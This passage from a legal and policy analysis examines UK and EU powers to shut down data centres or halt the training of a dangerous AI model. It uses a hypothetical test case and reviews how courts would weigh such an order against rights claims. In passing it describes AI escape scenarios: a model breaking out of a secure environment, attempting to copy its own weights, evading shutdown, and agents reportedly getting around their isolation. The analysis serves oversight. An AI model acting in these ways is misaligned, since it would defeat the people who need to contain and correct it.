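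However, the developer in the test case is the data centre's customer, not its supplier. A minister could stop the operator from using the developer's older models to run its cooling or security systems, but the operator could still rent chips to the developer.

A minister might try naming the chip manufacturer as the supplier and forbidding the operator to use the chips for the dangerous training run. The tabled wording might allow this, because the risk need only arise from the *use* of someone else's goods. But the government justified the power by citing the danger that suppliers, particularly those with ties to hostile states, might spy, sabotage systems or cause disruption. A court would probably object if a minister used it when nobody had concerns about the chip manufacturer.

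### Sobel's last-resort powers

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a more direct solution, new clause NC12, in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026). Eleven other MPs from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents supported it. The clause would have allowed regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre "used or deployed". The minister would have gained this power only once the regulations were made.

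The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. There is a security or operational compromise of the computers or networks behind essential services.
2. An AI system that a data centre "used or deployed" caused the compromise or contributed to it, autonomously or not.
3. The compromise is reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

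The clause defined "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to those who provide essential services. A model used only by its developer's staff would probably not have met that definition, because the staff are unlikely to count as a substantial number. So even if an internal model had escaped and cut off the electricity, the minister might have had no power to shut down the data centre it came from. The first condition also required that a compromise already exist, so a forecast of one would not have been enough for any model, internal or public.

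Much of the clause was about preparing for a shutdown. Operators of data centres that train or run AI would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. These duties did cover training sites, so an operator might have had to install shutdown equipment for a cluster even if the internal model there could not trigger a shutdown. After a shutdown, the data centre could have restarted only once it had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

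The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown order and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The order would not have needed Parliament's approval, unlike emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act.

If the minister suspected that an operator was breaking the preparation rules, the regulations could also have let officials close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. The operator could then have applied to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation. The clause gave operators this right when officials intervened, but it was unclear whether they could also use it against the original shutdown order. They could still have challenged that order through ordinary judicial review. The clause also made it a crime to breach the preparation rules but not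 to ignore a shutdown order, so the regulations would have had to make that a crime.

### What the Lords changed

The Commons passed the Bill without Sobel's clause. In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding proposed a revised version. It extended the preparation duties to companies that provide AI systems on a substantial scale, and set a maximum of two years in prison for breaking those duties.

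The revision also changed the trigger. An emergency could involve an AI system "operating from data centres *or* deployed on a substantial scale" (emphasis added). Read literally, that includes an internal model, because it runs in a data centre whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. The minister could not have ordered the model itself to be shut down, since that power still covered only widely available systems, but could have shut down the whole data centre, stopping the work of the developer and every other customer. The revised clause still required the compromise to exist first, so it would not have helped in the test case until the model had done something.

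Clement-Jones also proposed a permanent role for the AI Security Institute, which would have suited the test case better. The Institute could have set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspected them and examined their developers' practices. It could have used these powers when a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the computers behind essential activities, even if the system had not been released and no incident had occurred. If a system failed the standards, the Institute could have required remedial action, such as suspending its deployment. The proposal did not mention training, but its list of remedies was open-ended. Ministers would first have had to make regulations defining a frontier system and setting out an appeals procedure.

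Another amendment, from Kidron, Clement-Jones and Harding, would have set "red lines" for some AI products, including evading shutdown and copying or improving themselves without human help. A product would have needed the Institute's approval before anyone made it available in the UK, so a developer could have avoided the check by keeping the model in-house.

The government rejected a shutdown power in September. In October it put forward a clause of its own.

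### The government's clause on loss of control

On 12 October, AI minister Narayan told Parliament that Britain must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The minister said the country could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks, and announced a specialist team for major incidents involving agents. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) added that the government would consider using the Bill to address loss of control, and would look at how companies should identify and report near misses.

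The government tabled its clause a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. The clause provides for inspections, tests and penalties, though it leaves important definitions to the secondary legislation. It is close to a power to make steering orders, but does not contain the shutdown power Sobel wanted.

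The main dispute is whether the clause can apply to AI developers or only to the essential services that use their models. Smith argues that it can apply to developers anywhere in the world. If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier", a category the Bill created for firms whose failure could disrupt essential services. Smith thinks this could apply even to a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to build on.

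The government's announcement instead emphasises protecting hospitals and utilities, and working out the details with the operators who would have to deliver them. On the narrower reading, officials could inspect a developer only in connection with what it supplies to those services. Smith's reading is plausible for a developer that sells directly to a power company, but less so for one whose open model the power company downloaded.

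Neither reading clearly covers an unreleased model. Even if the developer in the test case became a critical supplier because of its older models, it could argue that inspectors have no power over a model it supplies to nobody. The government could answer that an internal model with access to the company's code and servers might sabotage the products that essential services rely on. That answer is strong in the test case, where the unreleased model does most of the company's engineering. The regulations could settle this by stating that inspections cover models used internally.

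### Arguments for and against a shutdown power

Supporters of new powers, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, point to a gap in the existing ones. Somani and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, want the government to have containment plans ready before a loss of control. A plan that involves switching off a cluster will need someone with the legal authority to order it. The Cabinet Office expects that an incident involving AI agents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually handle.

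ControlAI's proposed permanent ban on superintelligent AI would go further by covering internal research before any emergency. Adopting it would be a much bigger decision than creating a last-resort power, because it would stop the work even if nobody had identified a dangerous model.

Ministers objected in September that a British block would do little while the model survived elsewhere. That is a good argument against relying on a British shutdown power alone, but a weaker one against having the power at all. If the dangerous copy is in a British data centre, as in the test case, a shutdown could at least stop that copy, and the drills would prepare the operator to do it without cutting off hospitals that rely on the same data centre.

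Industry's reaction was also mixed. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports support for protecting national security but also a warning that British firms need to depend less on foreign technology. A shutdown power might make that dependence more damaging, because a minister who shut down a popular model would also disable the British services built on it.

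Other critics object to how the government is making the law. Smith complained that the AI clause arrived so late that a single day's debate would probably be the only real chance to examine it. The Commons had finished its detailed work on the bill four months earlier, so MPs could consider the clause only among the Lords' changes. Two Lords committees that check bills for constitutional problems and excessive ministerial powers had reported by 21 July, before the government tabled either the supplier power or the AI clause. Parliament will get another vote on the later regulations, but it can normally only accept or reject them, not amend them.

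### The British data centre in the test case

None of these powers helps under the law in force in December 2026. A minister could ask the operator of the British data centre to disconnect the developer's cluster, but the operator could refuse without breaking the 2018 regulations. It might also worry that the developer would sue for breach of contract if it complied. A lawful direction would give it a much better defence than a minister's request.

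Once Part 4 is in force, the minister could probably direct the operator to isolate the cluster within a day or two. Inspectors could enter the data centre to check that the operator had complied, but not to run safety tests on the model. For those tests, the government would need the regulations under its AI clause to cover unreleased models. If they covered only AI that essential services already use, inspectors could test the older models but not the one the evaluators fear.

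## Scientific freedom, property rights and court review

A direction to disconnect the developer's cluster would protect the data centre's operator from a breach of contract claim only if the direction was lawful. The developer would argue that the direction violated fundamental rights, and it could argue the same against a halt order made under any other power. Courts in Luxembourg and London have heard similar arguments from a television channel, a bank and a yacht owner after governments took hurried action against them, and only the bank won.

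### The rights a developer would invoke

In the EU, the developer would rely on the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 13 provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property. Article 52(1) allows these rights to be limited only by measures that have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, serve an objective of general interest and are proportionate.

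The Charter always binds the Council and the Commission, but it binds national governments only when they implement EU law. The Court of Justice interprets that condition broadly. In a 2020 judgment, extracted in *CJEU Case C-66/18 / Judgment* by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), it held that a government implements EU law whenever it restricts free movement and justifies the restriction on public-interest grounds. If French ministers stopped the Paris staff from using a cluster in another member state, the Charter would probably apply. If everything happened inside France, the developer might have to rely on French constitutional law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

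The European Convention on Human Rights binds every EU member state and the UK, where courts apply it through the Human Rights Act 1998. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights stopped being part of British law after Brexit. The Convention has no article on science or business, so a developer in London would rely on Article 10, on freedom of expression, and Article 1 of Protocol 1, which protects the possessions of companies as well as people. A British court can quash a minister's order that breaches these rights, but it can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, and the Act stays in force. If an Act halted the developer's work, the halt would continue even if the developer won in court.

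### Whether a company has scientific freedom

Kosta and Müller-Elmau (2026) point out in *Mapping Article 13* that by January 2026 the Court of Justice had decided only one case under Article 13, *Commission v Hungary* (2020). A 2017 Hungarian law let foreign universities operate in Hungary only if they also taught in their home country. Those from outside the European Economic Area also needed a treaty between their home government and Hungary's. The best-known target was the Central European University in Budapest. The Court ruled against Hungary because the conditions could deprive universities of the autonomous organisation they need for research and teaching.

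That ruling established that Article 13 can protect institutions, not only individual scientists. But the Court relied on the article's second sentence, under which "academic freedom shall be respected", and an AI developer is not a university. A developer would have to rely on the first sentence, on scientific research, which the Court has not yet interpreted.

The article's wording helps the developer because it protects an activity without specifying who must carry it out. Companies can also hold other Charter rights, such as freedom of expression. The article's purpose helps the developer less. Kosta and Müller-Elmau group the philosophical justifications for academic freedom into three kinds: the search for truth, the needs of democracy, and personal autonomy. A company that publishes its findings can appeal to the first two, but one that keeps its most capable model and its methods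 secret contributes little to public knowledge or debate, and its scientists work on what their employer chooses.

A court might assume that Article 13 applies and move on to proportionality. Whether it applies would still affect the result, because the Court of Justice allows authorities to limit the freedom to conduct a business in many ways. A developer with only its business and property rights would therefore have a weaker case. The EU may settle the point by legislation, since the Commission plans a European Research Area Act that would write freedom of scientific research into law.

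In the UK, individual scientists have a stronger claim than the company. *Academic freedom in Europe* finds that the European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, protects the free speech of individual academics, while the Court of Justice protects the autonomy of institutions. A ban on discussing test results with colleagues would clearly restrict expression. It is harder to argue that a ban on training a model does so, because a training run communicates nothing to anyone. The company could reply that research must be done before it can be reported, but a British court would probably treat a halt to training mainly as a limit on property.

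Germany protects research more strongly. Article 5(3) of its constitution, the Basic Law, declares research free. The legislature can limit most German rights for ordinary public purposes, but the state can restrict research only to protect another constitutional value, such as human life, and it needs a statute to do so. The Federal Constitutional Court defines science broadly, as any serious and planned attempt to find the truth, and German scholars generally include industrial research.

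This would make a halt near Frankfurt harder to justify than one in Paris, although protecting life from an escaped model is the kind of reason German law accepts. The American parent could not invoke Article 5(3). Companies from outside the EU do not have such rights under the Basic Law, which is why the US law firm Jones Day failed in 2018 when it challenged a search of its Munich office. A German subsidiary or the scientists would have to sue instead.

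The order's wording could reduce the conflict with all these rights. A model has no scientific freedom, so an order that stopped the model's work but let staff continue their own research by other means would interfere less with their scientific freedom.

### Controlling property and taking it

Human rights law distinguishes between taking property and controlling its use. A 60-day halt is a control on use, because the company would still own its chips and model weights, could sell its older models, and would regain full use of everything when the order ended. Deleting the weights would be a taking, and an order with no end date that left them without any practical use would in effect be one too.

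A state that takes property must normally pay compensation related to its value. It usually need not pay if it only controls how the property is used, though offering to pay makes the measure easier to defend. A company could not claim for every sale it hoped to make, because expected income counts as a possession only once the company has earned it or has an enforceable right to it.

### Urgent orders against one company or person

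On 9 October 2009, the British Treasury ordered the whole UK financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The bank lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal but won in the UK Supreme Court in June 2013, in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)*. By five votes to four, the judges found it arbitrary to single out one bank, because any comparable bank posed the same risk. The Treasury had also defended the order in court with reasons that ministers had not given to Parliament. By six votes to three, the judges held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before making the order.

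The bank had served two companies involved in the nuclear and missile programmes, but UK Human Rights Blog (2013) notes that the bank did so unknowingly, despite careful procedures to prevent it. A frontier developer that had followed its own safety rules would compare itself to the bank.

The leading recent case, *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), went the other way. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the UK government froze the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman, and detained a yacht in London that belonged to a company, Dalston Projects. The UK Supreme Court rejected the yacht owners' challenge unanimously and Shvidler's by four votes to one. The majority gave ministers a wide margin of judgement on how to respond to the invasion, and held that each sanction had only to make a "plausible contribution"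 to the combined effect of all of them.

Lord Leggatt, who dissented on Shvidler's appeal, thought the government had not shown any rational link between freezing Shvidler's assets and restraining Russia. He also said that judges abdicate their responsibility when they defer to ministers on whether an order is fair. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) argues that this criticism goes too far, because the majority did assess fairness for itself, while giving weight to the government's view.

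In June 2026 the Court of Appeal sided with the government, as the court in *Shvidler* had. The case concerned the Home Secretary's July 2025 ban on the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation. The High Court had found the ban unlawful in February 2026, partly because the minister had not followed her own policy. Five appeal judges reversed that decision and held that the ban struck a fair balance with freedom of expression and assembly, according to Landmark Chambers' *Court of Appeal finds proscription of Palestine Action lawful* (2026). Solicitors Journal expects the ruling to shape challenges to national security decisions for years (*Court of Appeal overturns Palestine Action proscription ruling*, 2026).

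The closest EU case is about a broadcaster. On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the Council banned RT France, a French company funded by the Russian state, from broadcasting in the EU until 31 July. The company sued in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, and lost. In *RT France v Council of the European Union* (2022), the court found that the Council had a clear legal basis and concrete, precise and consistent evidence that RT France was under Russian state control and had supported the attack. It also found that the ban was temporary and left the company free to conduct research and interviews and to broadcast outside the EU.

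*RT France v. Council* (Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof, 2022) calls the ruling an arguably "deeply-problematic" application of human rights law. But the General Court has kept to this approach, and in 2025 it dismissed a similar challenge by three internet providers that had to help enforce the broadcasting bans (FRA's *CJEU CASE T-307/22 / Judgment*). A data centre operator that went to court to avoid disconnecting a customer could expect the same result.

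These precedents have limits because all except the Palestine Action ban concern foreign policy, where judges defer to governments most. The Council also had much more latitude in *RT France* than it or the Commission would have when applying a product safety law. Even a British court that deferred to ministers on the danger would ask to see the technical evidence.

### A basis in law

A court first asks whether the law allows an order and whether the company could have foreseen it, and only then whether the order is proportionate. That first test may be the hardest for a halt order to pass. A law can leave officials a lot of discretion if it indicates clearly enough how they may use it. The General Court applied the foreseeability test leniently to the Council, finding it foreseeable that a state-funded channel supporting a war might face a broadcasting ban, although no earlier law had specifically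 mentioned one.

A developer would argue that nobody could tell from the AI Act that a request for "mitigation measures" might close a laboratory, or from French law that "any useful measure" covers software research. These objections are good but not decisive, because emergency powers have to be worded generally. An order to halt work would be safest under a law that explicitly mentions the training or use of AI models, but no power to order a halt in force in December 2026 does so.

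### Proportionality and the 60-day halt

British and EU courts apply nearly the same proportionality test. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) reproduces Lord Reed's four-step version from *Bank Mellat*.

The order must have an aim important enough to justify limiting a right. Preventing people from losing control of a dangerous AI system clearly qualifies. The authorities should give one reason and keep to it, because the Treasury's change of reasons helped Bank Mellat's case against it. Keeping to one reason is awkward for the Council, because a pause under Article 122 needs an economic aim to have a legal basis, but the best justification for limiting scientific freedom is public safety.

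To meet the suitability test, the order must have a rational connection to its aim. The developer would point out that its American parent could resume training from a saved copy, possibly within days. The government's best answer is *Shvidler*, in which ministers did not have to show that freezing one man's assets would change Russian policy. By the same reasoning, they should not have to show that a British halt would stop the model everywhere, only that it would plausibly contribute to the aim, such as by delaying the next version by a few weeks or keeping one copy where inspectors can test it.

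That argument is much stronger if American authorities are acting too, since the Supreme Court looked at the combined effect of measures by Britain and its partners. If the order would delay the next version by only two days, a judge might agree with Lord Leggatt that there was no real connection. The research continuing abroad would also help the authorities in one respect, because the judges in *RT France* treated the channel's freedom to broadcast elsewhere as a reason why the ban was not too severe.

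The developer might also argue that it had been singled out, as the bank was. If three rival companies have models with the same abilities, halting only one of them looks arbitrary. The evaluators would have to report something specific to this model, for instance that it tried to copy its own weights in tests and the rivals' models did not. The Council could avoid the problem by pausing every training run above a compute threshold, but it would then have to justify stopping companies that nobody had warned about.

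*Less restrictive means.* An order fails if a milder measure would have achieved the aim. Under Lord Reed's wording, the milder measure must not "unacceptably" compromise the objective, so it does not have to work quite as well. The developer would have several to propose:

- training could continue in a cluster with no outside connections
- inspectors could test each saved copy before the next stage of training
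- staff could use the model for everything except developing its successor
- the company could cap the amount of compute at its current level.

The case for a 60-day halt is weakest on whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. Officials should be able to explain why each alternative would fall short. For isolation, they can point to OpenAI's agents, which found a way around theirs in July 2026. Testing each saved copy of the model is harder to dismiss. The authorities would probably have to argue that nobody has reliable tests for the abilities in question, or that the tests take longer than the next stage of training.

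*Fair balance.* Finally, the court weighs the harm to the company against the benefit to the public. Sixty days is short by the standards of these cases. RT France's ban was initially set to last five months, and Shvidler's assets had been frozen for more than three years when he lost his case. An AI company could lose more in two months than most businesses would, because its competitors would keep improving their models, but the court would weigh that loss against the harm to victims of an irreversible event.

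Having broken no law would not protect the developer from a halt order, just as it did not protect Shvidler from sanctions. Exceptions to the order would matter more. In both *Shvidler* and *RT France*, the judges stressed what the restrictions still allowed. Shvidler, for example, could apply for a licence to pay for his family's basic needs. A halt order should have a similar procedure, so that the developer can get permission for safety research or urgent security repairs.

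### Acting on uncertain evidence

The evaluators have forecast a danger, but none of the three main cases depended on a forecast about a new technology. EU law addresses this situation through the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before scientists have proved it. It is mainly a principle of environmental and health law, but the EU courts have also applied it to safety more generally.

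The most useful precedent is *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002). In 1998 the Council banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. Pfizer, the world's only producer, challenged the ban. The EU's own scientific committee had concluded that the antibiotic posed no immediate risk, but the Council relied on other studies, and the court upheld the ban. It held that the Council could act without proof of the risk, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, and that it needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed.

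The authorities could order a halt even if the developer found distinguished scientists who thought the model was safe, as long as the authorities explained why they preferred the evaluators' view. A trend line alone would not be enough evidence, but the risk would probably count as more than hypothetical if the current model had broken out of a secure environment in tests and the evaluators gave a reasoned estimate of how much more capable the next version would be.

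Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar approach in 2010, when it upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including in research. It reasoned that lawmakers have a special duty of care when scientists have not yet settled a technology's long-term consequences. But a legislature passed those rules after a full debate, and a police authority acting overnight could not expect the same deference from a court.

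The Convention may even require a government to act. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), experts had warned that methane might explode at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. The authorities took no effective action, and two years later an explosion killed 39 people. The European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life. A minister could cite the case to show that ignoring a credible warning has legal consequences too. The case would not prove that a halt was necessary, because the state can choose how it protects people, and inspections might be enough.

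A warning can also become less convincing over time. In *Shvidler*, the Supreme Court held that when ministers keep a measure under constant review, judges should consider all the evidence up to the hearing. A British court would therefore consider test results that inspectors obtained during the halt, whichever side they helped. EU judges, however, normally assess an act on the facts at the time of its adoption, so the Commission or the Council would need its case ready when it ordered the halt. All the evidence against RT France, for example, predated the ban.

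### Notice before the order

The Charter gives a person the right to respond before an EU authority takes a measure against them, and British common law has a similar rule, but both allow exceptions. The General Court held that the Council did not have to hear RT France before imposing the ban, because the situation was extremely urgent and a delay could have made the ban useless. In *Bank Mellat*, the Supreme Court accepted that a minister need not consult if doing so would be impractical or would frustrate the purpose of the order. It found that neither exception applied, because the bank could rearrange its affairs just as easily after the order as before it.

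Unlike the bank, an AI developer could use the notice to copy the weights abroad, so a court would probably accept an order that froze the weights and disconnected the cluster without notice. That exception to giving notice would not cover the rest of the 60 days, so the sequence suggested for Hesse, with a hearing straight after the disconnection, would suit British and EU authorities too.

Ministers could not avoid this duty by issuing the order as regulations. The Treasury's order against Bank Mellat was also secondary legislation, and the majority held that this made no difference when the order targeted one identifiable company. But according to Luo and Tan (2026), in *Non-Textual, Purposive Limits on Policy*, the High Court rejected the complaint that Palestine Action had no chance to respond before it was banned, although the court ruled against the minister on other grounds.

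An EU order issued without a hearing is invalid only if the company shows that a hearing might have changed the outcome. RT France could not show this, because the evidence was its own public broadcasts. The developer would find it much easier, because it has most of the test results and knows the model better than anyone, so it could plausibly have changed the authorities' minds.

### Secret evidence and suspension

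Some of the evidence might come from intelligence agencies or contain details that would help an attacker. British judges can hear such evidence in a closed hearing, without the company or its lawyers present. A security-cleared barrister, called a special advocate, represents the company's interests but generally cannot discuss the secret material with it. In an earlier *Bank Mellat* judgment, the UK Supreme Court (2013) decided by six votes to three that it could hold closed hearings itself. It then held one and found nothing in the secret material that affected the result.

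The EU courts can examine confidential evidence, but an authority cannot rely on evidence it refuses to show the judges. Secrecy may be less of a problem for a halt order than in terrorism cases, because much of the evidence would be test results that the developer already has.

As with a pause under Article 122, the developer would depend on interim relief, a court order that suspends the halt until the judges decide the case, because a judgment can take months or years. Even the General Court's fast-track procedure in *RT France* took four months and 19 days (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Grand Chamber of the General Court dismisses RT France's application*, 2022). Bank Mellat waited more than three and a half years. By the time the Court of Justice ruled against Hungary, the Central European University had moved most of its teaching to Vienna.

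To get interim relief from an EU court, a company must show that it has a serious case, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. RT France applied on 8 March 2022 and the court refused on 30 March, because the channel had not shown urgency and the balance of interests favoured the Council. A decision that took as long would use up 22 of the 60 days. Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable, because a court can award damages later, so the developer would have to argue that it was permanently losing its place in the market.

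British courts can decide within hours, and they also weigh the harm on both sides. The High Court and the Court of Appeal both refused to suspend the Palestine Action ban the day before it took effect. But the High Court suspended the forced sale of the chip designer FTDI because a sale is hard to undo. In an AI case, the government would argue that a model's escape is irreversible, whereas the company can restart a paused training run from its last saved copy. A judge who accepted that would probably leave the freeze in place but might let the company resume part of its work.

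A government that wins at this stage but later loses the case may have to pay damages. After winning its case, Bank Mellat sued the Treasury for more than £1 billion, and the two sides settled in 2019. In the EU, a company can claim damages only if an EU institution's breach of the law was sufficiently serious.

### Suspending the Convention

Article 15 of the Convention lets a government suspend some rights (known as derogation) during a war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The government could suspend freedom of expression and property rights, for example, but not protections such as the ban on torture. It must notify the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the Convention.

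The emergency must be actual or imminent, though the European Court of Human Rights held in *A and others v United Kingdom* (2009) that a state does not have to wait for disaster to strike. That case arose from the derogation the UK made after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 so that ministers could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency but ruled against the detentions because they were disproportionate and discriminated against foreigners.

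Derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights under Article 15 would achieve little for a halt order. The rights the developer would invoke already allow proportionate limits, and the order would still have to be proportionate under a derogation. Ministers would also have to prove a much graver emergency than the evaluators have described. The UK did not derogate even for the Covid-19 lockdowns. The EU Charter has no equivalent of Article 15, so the Council and the Commission would always have to satisfy Article 52(1) of the Charter.

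### What would save or sink a halt order

If the authorities had a clear legal power, human rights law would probably not stop them from freezing the weights, disconnecting the cluster and sending in inspectors for a week or two. They could do this on the evaluators' warning alone, if it was based on actual tests. The interference would be small, and the inspections would show whether anything more was necessary.

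A court would probably uphold the remaining weeks of the halt, up to day 60, if the inspectors' tests confirmed the danger, the company had been able to respond, and officials reviewed the order regularly and allowed exceptions for safety work. The order should also name the model and the activities it bans, instead of closing the whole London office.

A court could strike down an order even if the danger was real. The worst mistake would be to use a law that does not clearly cover research, because no evidence of danger would solve that problem. A court would probably also strike down a halt that targeted one developer while its rivals ran equally dangerous models, or one that officials renewed without new evidence. If inspectors tested the model thoroughly in the first two weeks and found it safe, the authorities would have to lift the order or expect a judge to do so.
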